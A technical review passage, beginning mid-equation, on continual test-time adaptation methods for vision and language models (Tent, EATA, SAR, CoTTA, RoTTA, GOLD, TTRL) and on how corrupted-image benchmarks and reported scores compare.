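where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training. A frozen model uses the mean and standard deviation of the source data, $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$. The adaptive version replaces them with $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, computed from the current batch, and leaves everything else alone.

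Suppose fog lowers the contrast and raises the brightness, so that a channel's value changes from $g$ to $ag+b$, with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(ag+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and the layer's output is the same as on a clear day. The correction is exact for changes of this form and partial for others. On a standard set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 43.5% for the frozen model and 20.4% with re-estimated statistics.

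Recomputing the normalization statistics from each test batch works only if the batch represents the current domain. Suppose a channel has the value 1 for cars and 0 for everything else. If half the source inputs were cars, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and a car comes out as +1 before the scale and shift. In a traffic jam where 90% of the batch are cars, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a car comes out as +0.33. The layer has removed most of the evidence for cars, just as it would remove a shift caused by fog. Very small batches cause problems even when the classes are balanced, because their means and standard deviations are noisy estimates.

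One compromise, which Maharana and colleagues describe, mixes the two sets of statistics:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N_0+n}\,\mu_t$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, and the source statistics count as if they came from $N_0$ further inputs. With $N_0 = 16$, a single image has a weight of 6% and a batch of 64 has 80%. The difficulty is choosing $N_0$ without labels to tune it on. Other methods keep a running average over batches, which is steadier but reacts late. If each new batch has a weight of 10%, nearly half of the estimate still comes from outside a tunnel seven batches after the car has entered it.

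Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from a single input and so has no batch statistics to replace. Wang and colleagues' road-scene network was a transformer with only one batch-normalisation layer, and re-estimating that layer lowered its score from 56.7 to 52.0. (The score is the average overlap, in per cent, between predicted and correct regions.)

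### Minimising entropy

The method that *Tent* introduced adds a gradient step. It measures the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Compute $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ from the batch and predict.
2. Compute the entropy of the predictions.
3. Move the scale and shift of every normalisation layer one step towards lower entropy: $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, and the same for $\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
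4. Use the new values for the next batch.

(Both *Tent* and the survey by Maharana and colleagues print a plus sign in step 3, which would raise the entropy.)

*Tent* updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. In its experiments, updating all the weights never improved on the frozen model. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but further updates made the model worse.

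The reason for minimising entropy is that confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, which *Tent* confirmed on corrupted images. But the entropy of a prediction contains no information about whether that particular prediction is right. Take a classifier with two classes and a logit $z$, which gives the first class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating the entropy gives $dH/dz = -z\,p(1-p)$, so a step of gradient descent is

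$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,z\,p(1-p)$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is positive, the step always moves $z$ away from zero. Suppose the first class is correct but $z = -0.4$, which gives it a probability of 40%. With $\eta = 1$, the first step adds $-0.4 \times 0.24$ to $z$, moving it to about $-0.50$. After ten steps, the model's confidence in the wrong class has risen from 60% to 90%.

In a real network, all inputs share the same scales and shifts, so an update can't change one input's logit alone. The benefit comes from this sharing. If most of the batch is on the correct side of the decision boundary, a step that makes those predictions more confident may also move a doubtful input to the correct side. Such a step can also turn correct predictions into errors when most of the batch is on the wrong side.

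*Tent* reports that adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographed house numbers. Adaptation also did not help on two test sets of new photographs, collected by repeating the procedures behind the original ones. The distribution shifts in these two sets are natural and fairly subtle, and rescaling and offsetting the model's features may be the wrong correction for them.

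### Choosing which inputs to learn from

If uncertain predictions are less reliable, a model can leave them out of its updates. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, tested this by adapting a network on different portions of a noisy image set, and found that including the most uncertain images lowered accuracy. Their method, EATA, minimises entropy with a weight for each input:

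$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - E(x)} & \text{if } E(x) < E_0 \text{ and } \cos(p(x), m) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction $p(x)$, and $E_0$ is a threshold, set at 40% of the highest possible entropy. With 1,000 classes, the weight rises from 1 just below the threshold to about 16 for a completely certain prediction. The second condition skips inputs whose predictions are too similar to $m$, a running average of earlier predictions. After a long run of cars, $m$ is close to a prediction of "car", so the method skips most further cars. On images with severe noise, the two conditions together reduced the error from 71.6% to 65.0%, while the model learned from only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

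Filtering by entropy doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the model is 95% sure that a grey car is road, EATA gives that image a high weight. The method therefore also penalises movement away from the source weights $\theta^0$, by adding

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

to the loss. The importance $\omega_i$ is the average squared gradient of the source model's loss with respect to weight $i$, a measure known as Fisher information. Weights that matter a lot for ordinary inputs therefore move less. Maharana and colleagues list this as information computed on source data, but Niu and colleagues compute it on about 2,000 unlabelled test images from familiar conditions, with pseudo-labels, and found 500 to be enough. That is easier to obtain than the training set, although someone still has to pick out the familiar images.

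Much the same group followed up with SAR in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which studied how entropy minimisation fails. Under severe noise, their network began to assign every image to the same class, which makes the entropy very low and the predictions useless. The gradients suddenly became large just before this happened and fell almost to zero afterwards. Cutting off large gradients directly worked poorly because a suitable limit depends on the model and the type of shift.

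SAR uses three measures instead. First, it drops inputs with high entropy, as EATA does. Second, it looks for weights where entropy stays low even if the weights move slightly:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\, \theta+\delta)$$

SAR takes a short step $\delta$ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A bad update then has less effect, because the surrounding loss is flat. SAR also resets the adapted parameters to their source values if a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold, which is a sign that the model has become too confident.

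The reset is simple, but it improved accuracy more than the search for flat regions did. With a vision transformer and images arriving in class order, plain entropy minimisation reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding filtering raised this to 53.1%, then the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5% and the reset to 58.2%. Most of the reset's gain came from images with snow and frost, where the model had still failed with the other two measures.

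Both methods are still common baselines, but later work relies less on entropy alone. DeYO (2024), covered in the survey by Maharana and colleagues, also checks how much a prediction changes when the image is altered. REM (2025) compares predictions on increasingly masked versions of the same image. Maharana and colleagues conclude that a self-training objective gives reliable gains only when paired with explicit protection against forgetting.

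### A slow teacher and a return to the source

CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed along with the continual version of the problem, doesn't let the model train directly on its latest predictions. It keeps two adapting copies of the source model, a student with weights $\theta$ and a teacher with weights $\theta'$. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher predicts. If the frozen source model is confident about the input, the teacher's prediction becomes the pseudo-label $y'$. If not, $y'$ is the average of the teacher's predictions on 32 randomly altered versions of the image.
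2. The student takes a gradient step to reduce $-\sum_c y'_c \log \hat y_c$, where $\hat y$ is its own prediction.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student: $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$.
4. A random 1% of the student's weights return to their source values: $\theta \leftarrow M \odot \theta^0 + (1-M) \odot \theta$, where $M$ is 1 with probability $p = 0.01$ and 0 otherwise, independently for each weight.

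The method outputs the teacher's prediction. It uses the source model's confidence as a rough measure of how far the current domain is from the source. Wang and colleagues added this check because altering easy images sometimes made the predictions worse.

Step 4 limits the student's drift by removing, on average, 1% of the distance between each weight and its source value. If each update moves a weight by $g$ in the same direction, its expected distance $d$ from the source follows $d \leftarrow 0.99(d+g)$, which levels off at $99g$. Choosing weights at random takes little compute, but it treats important and unimportant weights alike. PETAL, a 2023 successor, restores only the weights with low Fisher information.

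The teacher changes much more slowly. With the usual $\alpha = 0.999$, an old state's influence halves in about 690 batches. Wang and colleagues' road-scene test had 400 images per weather condition, in batches of one, so at the end of the fog images, the teacher's pre-fog weights still made up about 67% of the average. This averaging smooths out brief errors, but it also mixes several conditions and eventually absorbs an error that the student keeps repeating. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that CoTTA still degraded when the same test sequence ran 100 times.

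In Wang and colleagues' test on the small photographs, each part of the method reduced the error. The error was 20.7% for Tent, 18.3% with the averaged teacher, 17.4% with averaged predictions added, and 16.2% with restoration added too. On the road scenes with real weather, the method improved on the frozen model by only 1.9 points.

Newer methods still use a teacher, but its knowledge comes from a different source. CoDiRe, which Maharana and colleagues list among the methods of 2026, uses a frozen copy of CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. Because this teacher never learns from the student, the student's errors can't feed back into the pseudo-labels and make them worse over time, though the teacher can still mislabel foggy images.

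### Balancing a skewed stream

A long run of car images biases both batch statistics and entropy minimisation. NOTE (2022) computes normalisation statistics for each image separately, so a batch full of cars no longer affects how an image of a pedestrian is normalised. It also keeps a memory of past inputs. RoTTA (2023) combines a class-balanced memory with a weight-averaged teacher and a more robust form of batch normalisation.

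When a class-balanced memory is full, a new input can replace one from the class with the most stored inputs. If a memory with 60 places starts out balanced across ten classes, a thousand consecutive images of cars will end up filling about six places. The model then adapts on the contents of the memory instead of the latest batch.

However, the memory sorts inputs by their pseudo-labels. If the model mistakes grey cars for road, it stores them as road, and the memory is balanced by pseudo-label but not by true class. The stored inputs also become outdated. A memory full of daylight images helps little in the first minutes in a tunnel, and a larger memory takes longer to refill. Maharana and colleagues also mention that privacy rules may require systems that handle medical images or run on personal devices to discard each input after use.

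### Adapters, prompts and stores of past domains

Another way to protect the source model is to freeze it and train only small adapters, which are extra branches beside its layers. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes $Wx + UDx$, where $D$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers and $U$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. Removing the adapters restores the source model exactly. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, $W$ has 589,824 entries, while an adapter with $r = 4$ has 6,144, about 1% as many.

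ViDA, a 2024 method, puts two adapters beside each layer. The high-rank adapter is meant to adjust to the current domain, and the low-rank one to hold knowledge that is useful across domains. ViDA estimates its uncertainty by predicting several times with random parts of the network switched off, and gives the high-rank adapter more weight when the predictions disagree. The adapters need training on source data before deployment, so ViDA cannot be used on a finished model whose training data are gone.

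A visual prompt is a small set of learned values added to the input, such as a border of pixels or extra tokens in a transformer. Prompts are small enough that a system can keep several. DPCore maintains a collection of them, updates it according to how representative the new inputs are and how confidently the model classifies them, and replaces outdated prompts. It is designed for streams in which domains return and last for varying lengths of time. A method with a single set of weights may have too few images to adapt to a short domain, overwrite what it learned in the previous one, or carry over a correction that doesn't fit. KFF, from 2025, keeps separate prompts for the classes in each new domain and merges similar ones to limit the collection's size.

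GOLD, which Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Golden Subspace*, reduces the addition to a few dozen numbers. It starts from a fact about the last layer. If the classifier computes its scores as $Wf$ from a feature vector $f$, only the part of $f$ that lies in the space spanned by the rows of $W$ can affect the scores. The smallest change in features that produces a desired change in scores therefore lies in this space, which has at most one dimension per class. GOLD chooses $r = 64$ directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, and adjusts the features by

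$$f \leftarrow f + V\big(s \odot (V^\top f)\big)$$

where the vector $s$ contains the 64 trainable numbers. With $s = 0$, the features stay as they were. An averaged teacher and the stored mean features of the source classes provide the training signal for $s$.

GOLD takes its directions from the eigenvectors of $G$ with the largest eigenvalues. It starts with $G = W^\top W$ and updates $G$ with a running average of $vv^\top$ over confident inputs, where $v$ is the gradient of the highest score with respect to the features. Lai and colleagues say this update brings in information about the target domain. For a linear classifier, $v$ is the row of $W$ for the predicted class, so the update adds information only about how often the model confidently predicts each class. A long traffic jam would therefore shift the directions towards cars.

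### What each method assumes about the stream

Niu and colleagues showed how much these assumptions matter by running Tent on networks with different normalisation layers, using the most severe level of image corruption. With batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 18.0% for the frozen model to 2.1% when the images arrived in class order and to 0.1% when they arrived one at a time. With a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation, accuracy rose from 29.9% to over 47% in both cases. But when 15 types of corruption were mixed, Tent reduced the transformer's accuracy to 16.5%, while SAR reached 57.1%. Tent still tends to reinforce errors even when changing the normalisation layer removes its dependence on the batch.

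Receiving images one at a time is less of a problem if the system can store recent ones. On images with severe noise, accuracy with EATA's filters was 0.1% using one image at a time and 32.4% using a sliding window of the last 64 images.

Researchers pay less attention to how long a stream stays in each domain. On the same noisy images, re-estimating the statistics gave 15.5% accuracy. Tent, which adds gradient steps to this, reached 15.2% on a sample of 2,048 images, 20.9% on 10,000 and 28.4% on all 50,000. The gradient steps therefore contributed almost nothing in the first few thousand images. A car that drives through a patch of fog in ten minutes may benefit from new statistics but gain little from gradient steps.

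The table compares the main methods. The entries on time are based partly on the update rules. A dash means Maharana and colleagues list no requirement.

| Method | Batch size | Class balance | Time in each domain | Needed besides the source weights | Normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | Large enough for a reliable mean and variance | Needed in each batch | One batch | Nothing, or stored source statistics | Batch |
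| Tent | Large, with batch normalisation | Needed, with batch normalisation | Thousands of images for most of the gain | Nothing | Batch in the original design |
| EATA | Several images, or a sliding window | Needed, with batch normalisation | Similar to Tent | 500–2,000 unlabelled images from familiar conditions | Batch in the original design |
| SAR | One is enough | Not needed | Long enough for gradient steps to add up | Nothing | Group or layer |
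| CoTTA | One can be enough | No specific safeguard | Long, as the teacher changes slowly | Nothing | Any |
| NOTE | Matters less, as statistics come from single images | Not needed | Long enough to refill the memory | Nothing | Batch |
| RoTTA | – | Not needed | Long enough to refill the memory | Stored source statistics | Batch |
| ViDA | – | – | – | Source data to train the adapters in advance | Any |
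| DPCore | – | – | Can be short, and domains can return | A small source sample or its statistics | Any |
| GOLD | – | Skew tilts the chosen directions | – | Mean source features of each class | Any |

(Group normalisation, like layer normalisation, uses statistics from a single input.)

### The same ideas in language models

Text streams change too, for example when a question-answering system trained on clean English receives mistyped text, speech transcripts or Arabic. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such changes and a method that modifies CoTTA in three places.

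The first change concerns pseudo-labels. If the teacher is uncertain, it predicts several times with random parts of the network switched off. From these predictions, the method computes a consistency score $s_j$ for each class $j$. It discards the input if even the highest score is low, and otherwise replaces the teacher's prediction $p$ with

$$\text{softmax}\big(\text{softmax}(s) \odot p\big)$$

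where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. All the numbers inside the outer softmax lie between 0 and 1, so no class can come out more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as another. The new pseudo-label is therefore always soft. For uncertain inputs, this is close to the opposite of entropy minimisation, which pushes them towards certainty.

The second change makes the teacher's speed depend on the stream. The method tracks the main directions of variation in the text features and measures how far they move, as a distance $d$. The teacher's new weights minimise

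$$d\,(\theta' - \theta_{\text{student}})^2 + (1-d)\,(\theta' - \theta_{\text{teacher}})^2$$

which gives $\theta' = d\,\theta_{\text{student}} + (1-d)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}$. CoTTA's fixed $\alpha$ thus becomes $1-d$, kept within a set range, and the teacher learns faster when the text changes more. This is a gamble, since a large change is also when the student's pseudo-labels are least reliable. It paid off on the benchmark, where it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.7% to 45.3% when added to a plain teacher and student.

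The third change, which had the largest effect, is to restore randomly chosen weights in the teacher instead of the student. Averaged over six streams of 7 or 11 tasks, the frozen model answered 54.2% of questions exactly right and the full method 55.9%. Without restoration, the method fell to 47.6%, below the frozen model, so much of its success on these streams comes from staying close to the source model. Tent averaged 26.8%, CoTTA 39.1% and SAR 52.1%. Liu and colleagues also tested a second source model with extra training for robustness, and again only their method beat the frozen model, by one point.

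Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, applies self-training to language models that write out their reasoning. The model generates many answers to the same unlabelled question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

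The vote can correct occasional mistakes, but not an error that the model makes most of the time. If the model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote among 65 attempts picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time, and when it does, the correct attempts get no reward. This is the same problem as in the two-class example at $z = -0.4$, with a reward in place of the entropy. If the wrong attempts are instead spread over six different answers at 10% each, the right answer still has 40% and nearly always wins. Majority rewards are therefore better suited to questions with many possible answers, such as calculations, where mistakes tend to scatter, than to multiple-choice questions or shared misconceptions.

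TTRL's reward has no term for a change of task, and a gain on one fixed set of questions would not show whether the model keeps its other skills as the questions change. Liu and colleagues' main comparison uses changing tasks, but it omits TTRL, and its models extract answers from a given passage instead of writing them.

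## Shifts made by experimenters and what tests on them measure

Most published scores for continual test-time adaptation come from tests on photographs that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the standard test sets in 2019 by applying 15 types of corruption to labelled images at five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C is built from 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100-C from 10,000 in 100 classes, and ImageNet-C from 50,000 larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

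The 15 types form four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital damage: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

### What the experimenter controls

The experimenter applies a corruption $c_{k,s}$, of type $k$ and severity $s$, to each labelled image $(x, y)$. The result is $(c_{k,s}(x),\, y)$, which needs no new annotation. The clean image is still available for comparison, so if a network recognises a bus in it but not in the foggy copy, the artificial fog caused the error.

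The cause of an error is rarely this clear with real photographs. ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, is meant to test changes of style. But *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that its images also differ heavily in shape and perspective, so an error on a cartoon dog may have little to do with the style.

Experimenters can also set the difficulty of a shift. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model's error ranges from 9.3% for brightness to 72.9% for impulse noise. If accuracy drops halfway through a stream, adaptation may have gone wrong, or a harder corruption may have begun. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) removed this ambiguity by testing a standard network on more than 463 million corrupted images and picking mixtures of two corruptions that kept its accuracy roughly constant, which is impossible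 with real weather.

### Turning a set of images into a stream

The sets themselves have no order in time, so the experimenter has to choose one. In the standard protocol, which Wang and colleagues introduced, each corruption type lasts equally long and then gives way abruptly to the next. Maharana and colleagues put the usual duration at 10,000 images on the two CIFAR sets and 5,000 on ImageNet-C. Other protocols relax one or more of these conditions:

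| Protocol | Order and duration of domains | Images within a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed order, equal durations, abrupt changes | One domain, classes mixed at random |
| Gradual severity | Each type rises from severity 1 to 5 and falls back before the next begins | One domain, classes mixed at random |
| Mixed domains | No order, since all types arrive together | Several domains |
| Class-correlated | As in the standard protocol | One domain, a few classes dominate |
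| Irregular durations (CDC) | Domains come and go unpredictably | Sometimes several domains |
| Recurring domains | Earlier domains return, in a fixed cycle or at random | Varies |
| Object tracks (ITD) | One corruption type per test | Successive views of the same object |

For class-correlated batches, experimenters draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. A parameter $\delta$ controls how unequal the shares are. With $C$ classes, the chance that two images from the same batch belong to the same class is

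$$\frac{\delta + 1}{C\delta + 1}$$

For ten classes, this is 11% at $\delta = 10$, hardly more than the 10% of a perfectly balanced stream, and 55% at $\delta = 0.1$.

CDC, or "continual dynamic change", applies the same distribution to domains instead of classes. One domain persists for a long stretch when $\delta$ is small, but the stream switches constantly when $\delta$ is large, producing the short, returning domains that DPCore was designed for. Maharana and colleagues note that only some methods have scores under CDC and that those scores are generally worse than under the standard protocol.

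Recurring streams are meant to test memory, but a low average error doesn't prove that a model remembers anything, because it might quickly adapt from scratch each time a domain such as fog returns. *SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the accuracy a model has lost on earlier domains from the speed at which it recovers when one of them returns. This distinction affects how good a safeguard looks. For example, resetting the model to its source weights prevents errors from accumulating but also deletes whatever the model had learned about fog.

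### Consecutive pictures of the same object

Ten car images in a class-correlated batch from a Dirichlet stream show ten different cars, while ten frames from a camera may show one car from almost the same angle. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, tested whether this difference matters by copying images within CIFAR-10-C batches to imitate a video clip. The error of RoTTA, the method with a class-balanced memory, was 27.6% on ordinary class-correlated batches and 66.8% on batches with copies. The frozen model's error was 44.1% on both.

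They then built a test set from real video, called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD). From a large object-tracking collection, they cut out the tracked object in every fifth frame, which gave over 220,000 images of more than 23,000 objects in 21 classes. Each object's images form a track, and the experimenters add the same type of artificial corruption throughout. The source model was trained on separate tracks and had an error of 9.4% on clean test images. The table gives its error at the highest severity, in per cent, and that of three adaptation methods:

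| Method | One frame per object | Whole tracks | Whole tracks, classes in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 62.4 | – | – |
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

SHOT-IM encourages confident individual predictions while keeping the predicted classes varied overall. This worked best when every image showed a new object and worst when a batch contained few classes. Random guessing among 21 equally common classes would give an error of 95.2%, so both Tent and SHOT-IM were roughly as bad as guessing on whole tracks. The frozen model's predictions don't depend on the order of the images, so its error should stay near 62%. If so, even RoTTA does worse than no adaptation when classes arrive in bursts.

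Adding a memory to Tent and SHOT-IM barely helped. Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected this was because the memory started empty and so lacked classes that hadn't yet appeared. They filled it in advance with patterns of random noise, each altered step by step until the network assigned it to a chosen class. On whole tracks, this cut SHOT-IM's error from 93.4% to 48.9%, but with classes in bursts the error only fell from 93.6% to 91.7%.

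ITD has the temporal structure of real video, but its fog is artificial and each test uses a single corruption type. It is harsher than a road-scene stream in one respect, because a tracked object fills the whole image and gives it one label, whereas a frame from a car contains road, sky, buildings and vehicles.

### The scores, and some that don't match

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA reached an error of 16.2%, against 20.7% for Tent and 43.5% for the frozen model. The survey by Maharana and colleagues lists the same scores and adds 13.9% for RMT, a teacher–student method that also pulls the features of test images towards the average features of the source classes. That version of RMT keeps training on stored source data. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) reports 14.5% without those data. The lowest figure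 in the survey, 12.6% for Continual-MAE, comes from a vision transformer and isn't comparable with the 43.5% baseline, which comes from a different network.

The improvement varies widely by type of corruption, which the averages don't show. CoTTA reduces the frozen model's error by an average of 46 points on the three types of noise, but 13 points on the four types of weather. On brightness it reduces error by 1.8 points, and Tent does worse than the frozen model, with 12.2% error against 9.3%. Someone choosing a method for a car should probably look at the weather columns before the mean.

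The survey's figures for ImageNet-C are harder to use. The table compares them with those in three papers that ran the experiments, all at severity 5 with a ResNet-50, a common image network. Errors are in per cent:

| Method | Maharana and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Döbler and colleagues | Press and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 65.2 | 72.1 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
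| Tent | 62.5 | 66.5 | 62.6 | 84.4 |
| EATA | 58.8 | – | – | 58.2 |
| CoTTA | 56.2 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| RMT | 54.8 | – | 59.8 (57.9 with source data) | – |

Press and colleagues report accuracy, so their 34.0% for CoTTA is an error of 66.0%, which is within a few points of the other two measurements. The survey's 56.2% is the outlier. Maharana and colleagues write that they took the survey's results from the original papers or from two benchmark studies, one of which is the paper by Döbler and colleagues. But 56.2% matches neither that paper nor CoTTA's own. The survey's 54.8% for RMT is also lower than any figure in the RMT paper, where the best variant reaches 56.4% using source data and four updates per batch.

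Stream length may explain some of the remaining differences. Press and colleagues used all 50,000 images of each type, 750,000 in total, which is ten times the usual length, and CoTTA's accuracy was falling towards the end. CoTTA's restoration rate may also have differed, since they give it as 0.1% of the weights at each step and Wang and colleagues give 1%. The longer stream matters more for Tent, which has no mechanism for returning to the source weights. Re-estimating statistics carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so neither length nor order can explain why the error of this method is 72.1% in one paper and about 68.5% in two others, though the choice of images or the batch size might.

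A discrepancy on CIFAR-100-C is more serious because it reverses the conclusion about whether Tent does better than the frozen model. The survey reports an error of 34.2% for Tent and 46.5% for the frozen model. Wang et al. and Döbler et al. both report 60.9% for Tent, with the error rising to 90.4% on the last corruption type. The original papers are the better source for these two test sets.

### What the standard test takes for granted

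Maharana and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the protocol. It tests only covariate shift, introduces no new classes, and uses a fixed list of 15 corruptions. Class frequencies stay the same, so a method with an unstated assumption of balanced classes does not score worse for it. The order is also fixed, and methods can exploit this even if nobody designed them to.

The order of corruptions has a large effect on error. When Döbler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-C corruptions from easy to hard, the error of teacher–student methods was 12% lower than with the reverse order. In the gradual-severity stream, CoTTA's error on images at severity 5 fell from 62.7% to 43.1%. This fits the theory of gradual self-training, in which a model adapts to mild shifts before severe ones. But the gradual stream presents each corruption in nine stages instead of one, which also gives the model more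 images to learn from, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gradual change from the effect of more data. Tent got worse on the gradual version of CIFAR-100-C, with an error of 75.9% at severity 5.

Testing at maximum severity makes adaptation look more valuable than it would be in milder conditions. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics reduces error by 23 points at severity 5 but by an average of 11 points across all five levels. Severity can also change how models rank, as *CNS-Bench* found when it compared frozen classifiers at seven levels of contrast. Severity 5 is still the convention, and *WISE-ATTA* (September 2026), which studies adaptation with few labels, follows it.

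Batches are usually large, with 200 images on CIFAR-10-C. Döbler and colleagues also ran RMT on single images, keeping the most recent ones in a sliding window. Its error on ImageNet-C was 59.9% with a window of 32 images, almost the same as with ordinary batches, and 72.0% with a window of 8.

A method's result can also depend on the network it adapts. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) compared methods on ImageNet-C using a vision transformer that had an error of 60.2% when frozen. Tent reduced the error to 55.0% and EATA to 51.8%, but CoTTA raised it to 89.3%. CoTTA had beaten the frozen model by 16 to 19 points on a ResNet-50 in all three original papers.

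### When the next batch won't wait

In the usual test, the next batch arrives only once the model has finished adapting to the last one. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested what happens when time is limited. On their graphics card, a frozen ResNet-50 took 38.7 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images, while Tent took 97.1. Tent's predictions were ready after 41 milliseconds, but its gradient step took another 56, during which the model couldn't start on the next batch.

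One of their tests models a camera that delivers a new batch every 39.9 milliseconds. If the model is busy for too long, it misses batches, and a missed batch counts as wrong. The score is therefore

$$U = \alpha \cdot \bar a$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches the model handles and $\bar a$ is its accuracy on them. On ImageNet-C, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches handled (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | Score (%) |
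|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 | 100 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 41.1 | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source weights, and CMF is a gradient-based method from 2024. Tent handled 41.2% of the batches, so it would have needed an accuracy above $18.2/0.412$, or 44.2%, on them to beat the frozen model. It reached 40.3%. SAR handled only 20.6% of the images, so it could not have matched re-estimated statistics even if it had classified all of those correctly.

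The other tests discount late predictions or cap the total time spent on adapting. Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it came first in 29 of 240 tests and did worse than the frozen model in 79. ETA, which never came first without limits, did so in 103. As the time limits loosened, the ranking of methods became more like the untimed one. When batches arrived at a quarter of the maximum rate, the average rank correlation between the timed and untimed rankings was 0.97.

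With a budget of one second, all six gradient methods had to stop adapting after the first few dozen batches at most. Five of them then dropped to 0.1% accuracy, chance level for 1,000 classes, because they had replaced the source model's normalisation statistics with running estimates that had not yet settled when adaptation stopped. The sixth, SHOT-IM, kept the source statistics and stayed at 32.2%. The flaw can be fixed, but an ordinary benchmark would not reveal it.

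The timings depend on the hardware. Sreeram and colleagues also reset each model between corruption types, so their main results leave out errors that build up from one domain to the next.

### Does artificial robustness carry over?

Taori and colleagues gave a discouraging answer in 2020, after testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict:

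$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the trend among standard models. If models with 75% accuracy on ordinary images typically reach 63% on new photographs, one that reaches 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Results on natural shifts were generally poor, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

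*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for road scenes. The study compared how segmentation models trained on ordinary street images performed on artificial corruptions at severity 3 and on the Swiss images of real fog, night, rain and snow. The two correlated very strongly, and the correlation was even higher for each model's worst corruption. The paper concludes that researchers don't need to collect photographs of bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same analysis in almost the same words, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

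These findings can both be true. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on ordinary images, 40%, 50% and 60% on corrupted ones, and 50%, 60% and 70% in real fog. Scores on corrupted images and in real fog correlate perfectly, yet no model has any effective robustness, because its accuracy on ordinary images fully predicts its score in real fog. A strong correlation in raw scores is enough for choosing the best of several frozen models, but it doesn't show that a technique that raises scores on artificial fog will also raise them on real fog. The findings also come from different tasks, and artificial fog is more like real fog than like the new photographs and video frames among the natural shifts tested in 2020.

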